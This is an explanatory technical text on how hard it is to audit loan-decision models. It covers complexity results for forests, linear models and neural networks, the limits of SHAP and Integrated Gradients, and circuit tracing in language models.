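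Three trees might give an applicant default scores of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.05, with a refusal threshold of 0.5. Soft voting would approve the applicant, because the average is 0.467, but hard voting would refuse by two votes to one. If the lender uses hard voting, TreeSHAP can divide the 0.467 exactly among the features, but it will then explain a score that meant approval, when the lender refused the applicant. Because the third tree's score is so low, the largest share may even go to a feature that made that tree favour the applicant, although the other two trees outvoted it.

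The auditor can replace the value in each leaf with that leaf's vote, 1 or 0, and run TreeSHAP on the altered trees. The shares then account for the two-thirds of the votes that went against the applicant. They do not show which features kept that figure above one half, and an explanation of the majority decision is much harder to compute.

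## Proofs of how hard each audit question is for each kind of model

A program can divide a forest's averaged score among the features in well under a second, but nobody has found a method as fast for the majority decision of the same trees. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, explains this difference. Researchers have used it to work out how hard each audit question is for each model family.

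### The classes and the questions

The theory looks at how running time grows with the size of the input, which here consists of the model's description and the applicant's features. It sorts problems into classes:

- P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
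- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof.
- #P contains the problems of counting how many such proofs exist.
- $\Sigma_2^P$ contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm could check in polynomial time if it also had an instant solver for coNP questions.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The best-known NP-complete problem is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. If P and NP differ, as most researchers believe, no problem that is hard for any of the last four classes has a polynomial-time algorithm.

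Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study five audit questions in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* They assume yes-or-no features and decisions to keep the notation simple, but their results extend to other kinds. Let $f$ be the decision, $x$ the applicant, $n$ the number of features and $S$ a set of features.

1. **Checking a sufficient reason.** Given $S$, is $f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$ for every $z$?
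2. **Smallest sufficient reason.** Given a number $d$, does a sufficient reason with at most $d$ features exist?
3. **Smallest change.** Given $d$, can changing at most $d$ features reverse the decision? Formally, do a set $S$ with $|S|\le d$ and an input $z$ exist such that $f(x_{\bar S}; z_S)\neq f(x)$?
4. **Counting completions.** Given $S$, for what share of the $2^{n-|S|}$ ways of filling in the other features does the decision stay the same?
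5. **Shapley values.** What is $\phi_i(x)$ if $v_x(S)$ is the expected decision when only the features in $S$ are known, and the features are independent?

An answer to the second question must use as few features as possible, whereas Darwiche and Hirth require only that no feature be unnecessary. A reason with five features can meet their definition even if another has only two.

The table combines these results with two studies of Shapley values. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) assumes independent features for most of its results. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) covers more versions of SHAP and more kinds of data. The table's last row concerns the score, and the other rows concern the decision.

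| Question | One decision tree | Tree ensemble | One linear model | One neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Smallest change | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
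| Shapley values of the decision | P | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Shapley values of the score, independent features | P | P if the trees' outputs are averaged or added | P for linear regression; #P-hard for logistic regression's probability | #P-hard with sigmoid units |

A single tree is easy to check because each leaf corresponds to a short list of conditions. To test whether $S$ is a sufficient reason, an auditor checks whether the applicant's values on $S$ contradict at least one condition for every leaf with the opposite decision. For a linear classifier, the auditor can find the smallest sufficient reason by assuming the worst possible value for every feature, then restoring the applicant's values one at a time, starting with the feature that makes the most difference, until the original decision returns.

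Every question about the decision falls into the same complexity class for tree ensembles and neural networks. These results therefore don't support the claim that a forest's decision can be audited after the fact and a neural network's cannot. They support that claim only for the score.

### Turning a formula into a forest

The proof that checking a sufficient reason is hard for a forest is short, and most of the other results for forests follow from it. The proof uses a construction that Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) applied to a closely related question in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*.

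A formula can join $m$ terms with OR, where each term joins some features or their negations with AND. An example with two terms is "(arrears and low income) or (high debts and a short time in the job)". Deciding whether such a formula is true for every input is coNP-complete. The formula's negation is an AND of ORs, the standard form for SAT, and the formula is always true exactly when no assignment satisfies the negation.

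The forest has two kinds of trees:

1. For each term, build a tree that tests the term's features one after another. Any failed test leads straight to a leaf that votes no. An input that passes every test reaches a leaf that votes yes.
2. Add $m-1$ trees that consist of a single leaf and always vote yes.

The forest now has $2m-1$ trees, so a majority is $m$ votes. If the formula is true for an input, at least one term is true and its tree votes yes. Together with the $m-1$ constant trees, that makes at least $m$ votes. If the formula is false, every term's tree votes no, and only the $m-1$ constant trees vote yes. In symbols, with $t_j(x)=1$ when term $j$ is true,

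$$(m-1)+\sum_{j=1}^{m} t_j(x)\;\ge\; m \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad t_1(x)\vee\dots\vee t_m(x).$$

The forest therefore says yes exactly when the formula is true.

After discarding any term that contradicts itself, we choose an applicant for whom the first remaining term is true, so the forest outputs yes. The empty set fixes no features, so it is a sufficient reason for this decision exactly when the forest outputs yes on every possible input, which means the formula is always true. A polynomial-time method for checking sufficient reasons would therefore also decide whether the formula is always true, so the check is coNP-hard. It also belongs to coNP, because a "no" answer can be verified by running the forest on one input that agrees with the applicant on $S$ but gets a different decision. The problem is therefore coNP-complete.

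The same forest settles three more rows of the table. If $d=n$, the smallest-change question asks whether any input at all gets a different decision, which means asking whether the formula can be false, so it is NP-hard. Counting the completions of the empty set means counting the inputs that make the formula true, a #P-hard problem. For Shapley values, suppose all inputs are equally likely. The values sum to the applicant's decision minus the average decision, so

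$$2^n\Bigl(f(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i(x)\Bigr)=\text{the number of inputs that make the formula true},$$

and anyone who could compute all the Shapley values quickly could count those inputs quickly.

The proof for the smallest sufficient reason is more difficult. Bassan and colleagues reduce an older problem about logical formulas to this question, and they report that an earlier proof of the same result had a gap.

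The construction also shows that a forest of small trees can be just as hard to audit. Deciding whether a formula is always true remains coNP-complete when each term has only three features, and each tree then needs three tests and four leaves. Soft voting does not make the audit questions easier. Every leaf in the construction stores 0 or 1, so the average exceeds one half exactly when most trees vote yes, and soft voting gives the same decisions as majority voting.

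### Averages are easy and votes are hard

For independent features, Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values and computing the model's average output are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. One direction follows from the calculation just given, which obtains the average from the Shapley values. The other direction, that Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time given a way to compute average outputs, is more surprising because the Shapley formula involves exponentially many groups of features.

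Suppose that each feature is 0 or 1, that the applicant has a 1 for all of them, and that feature $j$ equals 1 with probability $p_j$ in the population. Let $v_k$ be the sum of the expected outputs over all groups of $k$ known features. The Shapley weights depend only on the size of a group, so these totals are all that the formula needs. To find them, choose a number $\lambda>0$ and raise each probability from $p_j$ to $(p_j+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. If $\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f]$ is the average output in this altered population, then

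$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}\lambda^k v_k=(1+\lambda)^n\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f].$$

Calculating the right-hand side for $n+1$ different values of $\lambda$ gives $n+1$ linear equations, which determine $v_0,\dots,v_n$. To get one feature's share, the algorithm does this twice for the remaining features, once with that feature set to 1 and once with it set to 0, and combines the results using the Shapley weights.

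The average output of a tree is easy to compute, because it is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching that leaf. The average output of a soft-voting forest is the average of its trees' averages. For a majority-vote forest, the trees' averages are not enough. Suppose each of three trees votes to refuse half of all applicants. The majority can then refuse anywhere from 25% to 75% of applicants, depending on how the votes overlap. The share is 75% if a quarter of applicants get no votes for refusal and everyone else gets two, and 25% if a quarter get three votes and everyone else gets one. To find the true share, an algorithm has to examine the trees jointly, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

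Marzouk and colleagues conclude that SHAP is strictly easier to compute for soft-voting ensembles than for hard-voting ones. This holds for the score, but Shapley values remain hard to compute for a decision made by thresholding that score.

Dependence between features changes the complexity result only for conditional SHAP. For averaged trees, Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing interventional and baseline values stays in P even if a hidden Markov model generates the data. Such a model produces the features one after another from a hidden state, and it can represent both independent features and any dataset. Computing conditional values becomes NP-hard when the population is a list of past cases. According to Van den Broeck and colleagues, this happens even if the model just returns one of its inputs unchanged. They conclude that no correction could make TreeSHAP compute exact conditional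 values in polynomial time, unless P equals NP.

### Few trees or small trees

If a forest has only $k$ trees with at most $m$ leaves each, an auditor can examine every way of choosing one leaf from each tree. There are at most $m^k$ such combinations. Some are impossible, for example when one leaf requires a low income and another a high one. Each of the others describes a set of inputs that all get the same votes and therefore the same decision. In effect, the procedure merges the forest into one large tree.

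With this list, the auditor can answer four of the five questions:

- A set $S$ is sufficient if no combination with the opposite decision is compatible with the applicant's values on $S$.
- The smallest change is the one that reaches such a combination by altering the fewest features.
- The share of completions comes from adding up the sizes of the compatible sets.
- Shapley values follow as they would for a single tree.

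For any fixed $k$, the running time is polynomial. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is still NP-hard, as it is for one tree, but an auditor can quickly find a reason with no superfluous features by removing features one at a time and checking each time whether the remaining features still suffice.

Three trees with 1,000 leaves each give at most a billion combinations, which a computer can process. A hundred trees with eight leaves each give $8^{100}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise anyone who cares about explanations to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. But lenders use large forests because averaging many trees usually improves predictions, and the theorem does not show how much accuracy a lender would lose by using three.

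The exponent in $m^k$ grows with the number of trees, $k$. A method would be much more useful if its running time had the form $g(k)\cdot N^c$, where $N$ is the size of the forest's description and $c$ does not depend on $k$. Researchers call problems that have such a method fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT. Bassan and colleagues prove that checking a sufficient reason for $k$ trees is as hard, in this sense, as finding $k$ points in a network that are all directly linked to one another. That is the standard complete problem for a class called W[1], which researchers generally believe contains problems outside FPT. If so, every method for checking sufficient reasons has an exponent that grows with the number of trees. But if the number of leaves per tree is also bounded, $m^k$ depends only on $k$, so the first, third, fourth and fifth questions become fixed-parameter tractable.

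Small ensembles of linear models are harder to audit than small forests. With just two models, checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete and finding the smallest change is NP-complete. With five, finding the smallest sufficient reason is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. Bassan and colleagues prove the results for two models using the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. One linear test can rule out totals below the target and another can rule out totals above it, so together they can identify an exact match. A small number of trees cannot encode this problem as compactly because a forest can test each feature only against fixed thresholds.

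### Neural networks and the binarized exception

Combining several neural networks into an ensemble adds no difficulty, because a slightly larger network can compute the vote itself. A single network is already hard to audit, and often so is a very small part of one. A single sigmoid unit, which converts a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, computes the same function as logistic regression, so its Shapley values are #P-hard to compute even if the features are independent. Marzouk and colleagues also prove that baseline SHAP, the simplest version, is hard to compute.

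*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) reports an exception involving binarized neural networks, which restrict their weights and the outputs of their units to $-1$ and $+1$. Each unit switches on when at least $R$ of its inputs have the right sign. The paper measures such a network by its depth in layers, its width in units per layer, and the threshold $R$, which it uses as a measure of sparsity.

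Shapley values are still hard to compute for networks of limited depth, because even a network with one hidden layer can represent any AND of ORs. Limiting the width makes them easier to compute. An algorithm can go through the features one by one and keep a running count for each unit in the first layer. It can stop counting at $R$, so with $W$ units there are roughly $R^W$ combinations of counts to track, however many features the network has. The final counts determine the first layer's outputs and therefore the network's output. The running time is $R^W$ multiplied by a polynomial in the depth and the number of features. This is polynomial when $W$ is fixed, and the problem is fixed-parameter tractable with both $R$ and $W$ as parameters.

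The result shows that exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for some neural networks, but its scope is limited. With $R=10$, there are about a thousand combinations to track in a network three units wide and about $10^{100}$ in one a hundred units wide. Ordinary networks also use continuous weights, which make exact computation hard even for a single unit.

### What solvers manage on real forests

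All these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no fast method works on every forest, and the exceptions include forests built from awkward formulas. A forest trained on loan data may look nothing like those, so researchers have run solvers on trained forests to see how hard the questions are in practice.

Izza and Marques-Silva translate a forest into a logical formula. They divide each numerical feature into intervals at the thresholds the trees use, and give each interval a true-or-false variable. Each path through a tree becomes a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, this tree votes yes". Further rules count the votes. A SAT solver can then search for a counterexample, an input that shares the applicant's values on $S$ but gets a different decision. If the solver proves that none exists, $S$ is a sufficient reason.

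Their example is a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease from blocked arteries, good circulation, chest pain and weight. The forest classifies a patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70 as ill, by two votes to one. The simplest procedure starts with all four features and tries to remove each in turn:

1. Without weight, the solver finds no counterexample, so weight can go.
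2. Without circulation as well, it still finds none.
3. Without chest pain, it finds a patient whom the forest classifies as healthy, so chest pain stays.
4. Without blocked arteries, it finds another such patient, so blocked arteries stay.

Blocked arteries and chest pain together are therefore a sufficient reason, and neither is superfluous.

The researchers tested the method on 32 public datasets, using forests of 100 trees with depths between 3 and 8. On an ordinary laptop, an explanation took less than a second on average for all but three datasets. For one dataset with 64 features and ten classes, the average was 2.78 seconds, and the slowest case took 14.64 seconds. The method was faster than Anchor, a popular tool that looks for approximate reasons by querying the model, in more than 96% of cases, even though its answers, unlike Anchor's, come with a proof.

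These forests decided by counting their trees' votes. The researchers had to modify scikit-learn, a standard Python library, because its forests average the trees' probabilities instead. An auditor with an unmodified scikit-learn forest needs a solver that can handle sums as well as logic. Researchers had already applied such solvers to boosted trees and neural networks, but the purely logical translation was much faster for forests. The timings are therefore good evidence for voting forests of moderate depth and weaker evidence for forests that average the probabilities of fully grown trees.

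A solver normally finds one sufficient reason at a time. Ji and Darwiche (2026) compute all of them in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*. They first convert each tree into a logical circuit, then pass the circuits through a sorting network, a fixed sequence of pairwise comparisons that sorts any list. For true-or-false values, the larger of the two is their OR and the smaller is their AND, so each comparison becomes two logic gates. After sorting, the middle output is true exactly when at least half of the trees vote yes. This step took at most 7.11 seconds on 19 datasets, and at most 324 seconds with 1,000 trees.

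The resulting circuit is compact, but it is still hard to compute the reasons for a decision from it. The researchers therefore convert it into a larger circuit that gives the reasons quickly, but the conversion itself can be hard. It took 37 minutes per class for one forest of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 4, and 53 minutes for another with only 25 trees. Some forests of 100 trees took less than two seconds, so the number of trees is a poor predictor of conversion time. Each model needs to be converted only once, so the method suits a regulator with hundreds of complaints about the same lender better than a single applicant.

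Once the circuits were ready, listing every sufficient reason for a decision took less than a tenth of a second on average for 13 of the 19 datasets. On a radar dataset with 34 features, it took 77 seconds, and a decision had 761 sufficient reasons on average, although the forest had only 16 trees. All of these reasons are correct, but a refused applicant could hardly use a list that long, and someone would have to choose which reason to report.

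Ji and Darwiche also computed the smallest change that would alter each decision. On every dataset, this change involved fewer than two features on average. Knowing such a small change is useful to an applicant, but its size also suggests that many of these decisions were fragile. Some of the changes may be impossible for a person to make, however, because the calculation allows a feature to take any value.

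### Easy to compute and easy to read

Bassan and colleagues call a model computationally interpretable if an algorithm can explain its decisions efficiently. They distinguish this from whether a person can understand the model, and models often have one property without the other. Shapley values for an averaged forest of 1,000 trees can be computed in polynomial time, though nobody could read the forest. Logistic regression has one weight per feature, which anyone can read, but computing Shapley values for its predicted probability is #P-hard.

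For logistic regression, the difficulty depends on whether the auditor explains the weighted sum or the probability computed from it. With independent features, feature $i$'s share of the weighted sum is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$. The probability is harder to explain because it is a nonlinear function of the sum, so its average over all applicants depends on every combination of features.

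Even then, the hard cases need unusually large or precise weights. The proof uses the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is difficult only for numbers like these. Bassan and colleagues show that if a linear model's weights are small whole numbers, counting completions and computing Shapley values for its decisions both take polynomial time. The algorithm then needs to track only the possible totals. A credit scorecard that awards whole-number points fits this description, so the #P-hardness of linear models has little relevance to it.

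The hardness proofs also concern exact answers. An auditor can estimate the share of completions that preserve a decision by filling in the missing features at random 10,000 times, and the estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the truth, whatever the model. If all 10,000 samples give the same decision, the auditor can conclude that exceptions are rare, but has not proved that the reason is sufficient.

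### Which assumption each result needs

The entries marked P need no assumption, since each problem has a known polynomial-time algorithm. If P differs from NP, the problems marked hard or complete have no such algorithm. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for one tree and $\Sigma_2^P$-complete for an ensemble. It is harder for an ensemble only if NP differs from $\Sigma_2^P$, which does not follow from P differing from NP.

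The claim that the exponent must grow with the number of trees depends on the assumption that FPT differs from W[1]. This is a stronger assumption than that P differs from NP, because P = NP would imply FPT = W[1], and nobody has proved the converse. Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) gave researchers a good argument for the stronger assumption. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes ETH as the claim that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. More precisely, ETH states that formulas with $n$ variables and three variables per clause require at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c>0$. If FPT equalled W[1], ETH would be false, so accepting ETH meant accepting that the two classes differ.

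In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$ and that also counts the satisfying assignments. This removes the argument from ETH that FPT and W[1] differ, but it does not prove that they are equal. If they were equal, ETH would be false, but the converse is not known to hold. The question remains open, and there is less reason than before to be confident of the answer. The algorithms for a fixed number of trees are unaffected.

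P versus NP also remains open. A running time such as $2^{n/\log n}$ would refute ETH but still grow faster than any polynomial, so the NP-hardness, coNP-hardness and #P-hardness results stand. OpenAI's algorithm will not make a practical difference to auditors either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

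## Why neural networks resist a breakdown by input

Nobody has a fast exact method for computing the Shapley values of an ordinary neural network. Other methods can divide the network's score among its inputs, and some produce shares that add up exactly. But these shares support fewer conclusions than people often draw from them, and they are hard to check against the network's internal steps.

### Inputs and units without fixed meanings

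An auditor who has a network's weights can record every unit's output for an applicant. This record is as complete as the list of tests on the applicant's paths through a forest, but much harder to use.

In models that process images, a single input means almost nothing by itself. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives an insurer's model 150,528 numbers, none of which represents a dent in a car door. If the photographer had stood slightly further to the left, most of the numbers would have changed even though the dent was the same. A breakdown by pixel produces a heat map, which shows where in the image the model responded but not what it responded to. Loan models mostly avoid this problem because inputs such as income and missed payments are meaningful on their own.

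The amount of computation is a problem even for loan models. A tree of depth ten applies at most ten tests to each applicant. A small network with 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output performs 12,100 multiplications for each applicant, and usually no short list of them explains the score.

A single unit may also serve several unrelated purposes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, which occurs when a network has to represent more concepts than it has units. For example, two units can represent three concepts if each concept has its own combination of the two outputs, but then neither output alone shows which concept is present.

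### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation

The gradient is the slope of the score with respect to each feature at the applicant's own values. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the applicant's input $x$ and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

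$$\phi_i^{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),\qquad \phi_i^{\text{IG}}(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Averaging the gradient is useful because a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero at the input. Many networks use the function $\mathrm{relu}(t)$ in their units, which returns $t$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The score $1-\mathrm{relu}(1-t)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. At $t=2$ the gradient is 0, although the score is 1 higher than at the baseline of $t=0$. Integrated Gradients gives $t$ a share of 1.

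*Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) lists two conditions behind the method, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sensitivity requires a feature to get a non-zero share if the applicant differs from the baseline in that feature and the outputs differ. Implementation invariance requires two networks with the same output for every input to get the same shares. Path-dependent TreeSHAP fails the equivalent of this second condition for trees.

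Integrated Gradients is not the only method that meets its original conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the first uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under four other sets of conditions. The auditor still has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address interactions between features or the logic a network uses.

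Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score and works backwards. At each unit, it divides the amount received among the unit's inputs, usually in proportion to each input's contribution to the weighted sum. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Where a network multiplies two quantities, the method needs another rule to avoid counting the product twice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the "half rule", which halves the gradient at each multiplication. Relevance propagation is not designed for implementation invariance, so its shares can depend on how a network computes its output.

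### A positive share for a feature that lowers the score

Suppose that a network rates applicants by their number of credit cards, $t$, and that a higher score is better:

$$f(t)=3\,\mathrm{relu}(t)-4\,\mathrm{relu}(t-1)$$

This is a complete neural network with two hidden units. The score is 0 with no cards, 3 with one, 2 with two and 1 with three. For an applicant with two cards and a baseline of none, the slope is 3 on the first half of the line and $-1$ on the second half, so Integrated Gradients gives

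$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot 3+\tfrac12\cdot(-1)\right)=2.$$

SHAP with the same baseline also gives 2, since there is only one feature. The figure is correct, because the applicant scores 2 points higher than they would with no cards. But an applicant who got a third card because of the +2 would lose a point.

The gradient at $t=2$ is $-1$, which correctly indicates that another card would lower the score, but it is unreliable for larger changes. If the slope stayed the same down to $t=0$, giving up both cards would raise the score to 4. The score would actually fall to 0.

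In relevance propagation, the sign of the card count's contribution depends on how the method treats constants. The first hidden unit contributes 6 to the score and the second contributes $-4$. The second unit's sum is $2-1=1$, with 2 from the card count and $-1$ from the constant, so the proportional rule assigns $-4\times 2=-8$ to the card count and $-4\times(-1)=+4$ to the constant. The card count's total is then $6-8=-2$. A version that gives constants nothing would assign the card count the whole score, $+2$. The two breakdowns disagree about whether the cards helped or hurt, although both add up exactly to the score.

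### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this failure is not peculiar to one odd function. Their theorem covers every attribution method that meets two conditions. Completeness requires the shares to add up, as Shapley values do, to the applicant's score minus the average score over the baseline $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

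Linearity requires that in a model without interactions, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the same share as it would if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients if the network is smooth enough along the line from the baseline to the input.

The theorem also needs a sufficiently rich class of models. For any behaviour near the applicant, such as a score that falls as the feature rises, the class must contain models that behave that way there and follow straight lines elsewhere. Large enough networks with ReLU units can represent any such function. The baseline must also include values outside the applicant's neighbourhood.

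The researchers treat the auditor's task as a hypothesis test. The auditor sees only the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with the feature near the applicant or that it falls. The test's specificity is the probability that it accepts the first hypothesis when that is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that for any test,

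$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the model achieves equality, with both at one half, so no test based on the attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing.

The credit-card network shows why. Its score for someone with $t$ cards is $4-t$ from one card upwards. We can keep that part and replace the part below one card with a line of slope $\beta$ that meets it at $t=1$. The score with no cards is then $3-\beta$, so the attribution for someone with two cards is $2-(3-\beta)=\beta-1$. By choosing $\beta$, we can produce any attribution without changing the effect of a third card. If the score instead equals $t$ from one card upwards and we change it below one card in the same way, the attribution for two cards is $\beta+1$, which can also be any number.

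For every possible attribution, there is therefore one model whose score falls and another whose score rises. A test that rejects the first hypothesis with probability $h$ given that attribution does so for both models, so its specificity is at most $1-h$ and its sensitivity at most $h$, which proves the inequality. The general proof adjusts the model far from the applicant in the same way until the average over the baseline has the required value.

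The theorem shows that an auditor needs to know more about the model before drawing this kind of conclusion, not that every attribution misleads. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a limit on how steep the model can be is not enough, but the usual methods are reliable for a linear model. A lender could also train a network so that its score never falls as income rises, which would settle the direction of the effect without any attribution.

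The problem also arises outside worst cases. For models of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope at $x=1$ between 25% and 50% of the time under the paper's conditions on the baseline.

People use SHAP and Integrated Gradients to predict how a model behaves near the applicant, though the methods were arguably never meant for this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trials' hazard ratio, a comparison of patients' risk of death. But a value of zero can also occur when positive and negative effects cancel out.

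### Experiments on eight datasets

Trained networks might be simpler than the functions in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on real data. For each dataset they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting points.

| Dataset | What the networks predict | Average test result |
|---|---|---|
| Wine | Origin | 100% correct |
| Credit | Approval | 80% correct |
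| Chess | Outcome of a game | 99% correct |
| E. coli | Location of a protein | 85% correct |
| Abalone | Age | Mean squared error of 4.5 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digit | 99% correct |
| Fashion-MNIST | Item of clothing | 90% correct |
| CIFAR-10 | Object in a photograph | 80% correct |

They drew 20 test cases from each dataset. For each numerical feature, or for ten sampled pixels in an image, they made 20 copies of the case and varied that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They used the networks' outputs for these copies to determine the correct answers to two questions: whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varied more than it did for 80% of the features in a comparison sample. They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions alone, using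 40 different cut-offs.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum. On the tabular data, three methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better than guessing: the gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. On images, every method was close to guessing. The results were similar when the researchers varied the features by 1% to 50% of their range.

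The tabular experiments are good evidence about loan models because they include a credit dataset and small networks of a plausible kind. The image experiments matter less in practice, since people rarely use a heat map to predict the effect of changing one pixel. An auditor who wants to know what a change would do can avoid the problem by running the model on the changed input.

### Whether forests escape

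TreeSHAP's interventional values also meet the completeness and linearity conditions, and a forest can produce the same misleading attribution. Suppose a tree's score is 0 below 0.5 cards, 3 from 0.5 to 1.5, 2 from 1.5 to 2.5, and 1 above that. Someone with two cards gets an attribution of +2 relative to no cards, but a third card would lower their score by a point. The gradient doesn't help here, because a tree's score is flat between thresholds and jumps at them.

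With a random forest, an auditor can list the model's entire response to one feature. If the applicant's other features are fixed, the score can change only at a threshold that some tree uses for this feature. If 500 trees each test income ten times, there are at most 5,000 thresholds and 5,001 intervals between them. The auditor runs the forest once for each interval and gets the score and the decision for every possible income. The list shows where a higher income helps, makes no difference or hurts.

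A network with relu units also responds to one feature in finitely many straight pieces, but the model does not store the points where the pieces meet, and there can be far more of these points than units. For example, two relu units can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If each layer applies this function to the previous layer's output, the number of pieces doubles with every layer, so 20 layers have 40 units and more than a million pieces. Trained networks may have far fewer. Networks with smooth units, such as sigmoids, respond in a curve that has no straight pieces to list.

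The forest's advantage is greatest when the auditor varies one feature at a time. If income and debt each have 5,000 thresholds, there are about 25 million combinations of intervals, which is still manageable. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, and an auditor who varies all of them faces the hard problems described in the previous section.

### Looking for meaningful units inside the network

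Some researchers try to break a network down into internal units that a person can understand, and use those units to explain its output. Most of this work concerns language models, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next token. Their layers of neurons process the information at each token, and their attention layers move information between tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained a second network to imitate the neuron layers of a model. It has many more units than those layers, but a penalty during training keeps almost all of them at zero for any given token. They call these units "features", but here they are called sparse features to distinguish them from inputs such as income. Many respond to something recognisable, such as places in Texas. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, had 30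 million sparse features, of which about 235 were active per token.

Circuit tracing uses the sparse features to explain a particular output:

1. The researchers replace the neurons with sparse features and run the text through the model.
2. They add whatever correction each layer needs to reproduce the original model's output exactly. These corrections are called error nodes.
3. They hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the input to each sparse feature becomes a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones.
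4. They draw a graph of the contributions and remove the parts with little influence on the output.

In symbols, the input to sparse feature $t$ is

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier node $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. This sum is exact, like the path breakdown of a tree. But it describes the substitute model, and as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the substitute matches the original only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

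The researchers therefore check the graph by intervening on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct one from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the sparse features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that a representation of the state affected the answer. A breakdown by input word could not have provided this evidence, because "Texas" does not occur in the sentence.

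### What circuit tracing left unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published examples are successes and capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the model wrote rhyming poems, they found sparse features for a planned rhyme in about half of the cases. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the plan.

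The substitute models have considerable errors. The normalised reconstruction error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5% for a smaller model with 18 layers. Without error nodes, the best substitute for the smaller model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, although Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest prompts. A replication in Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reached 59%.

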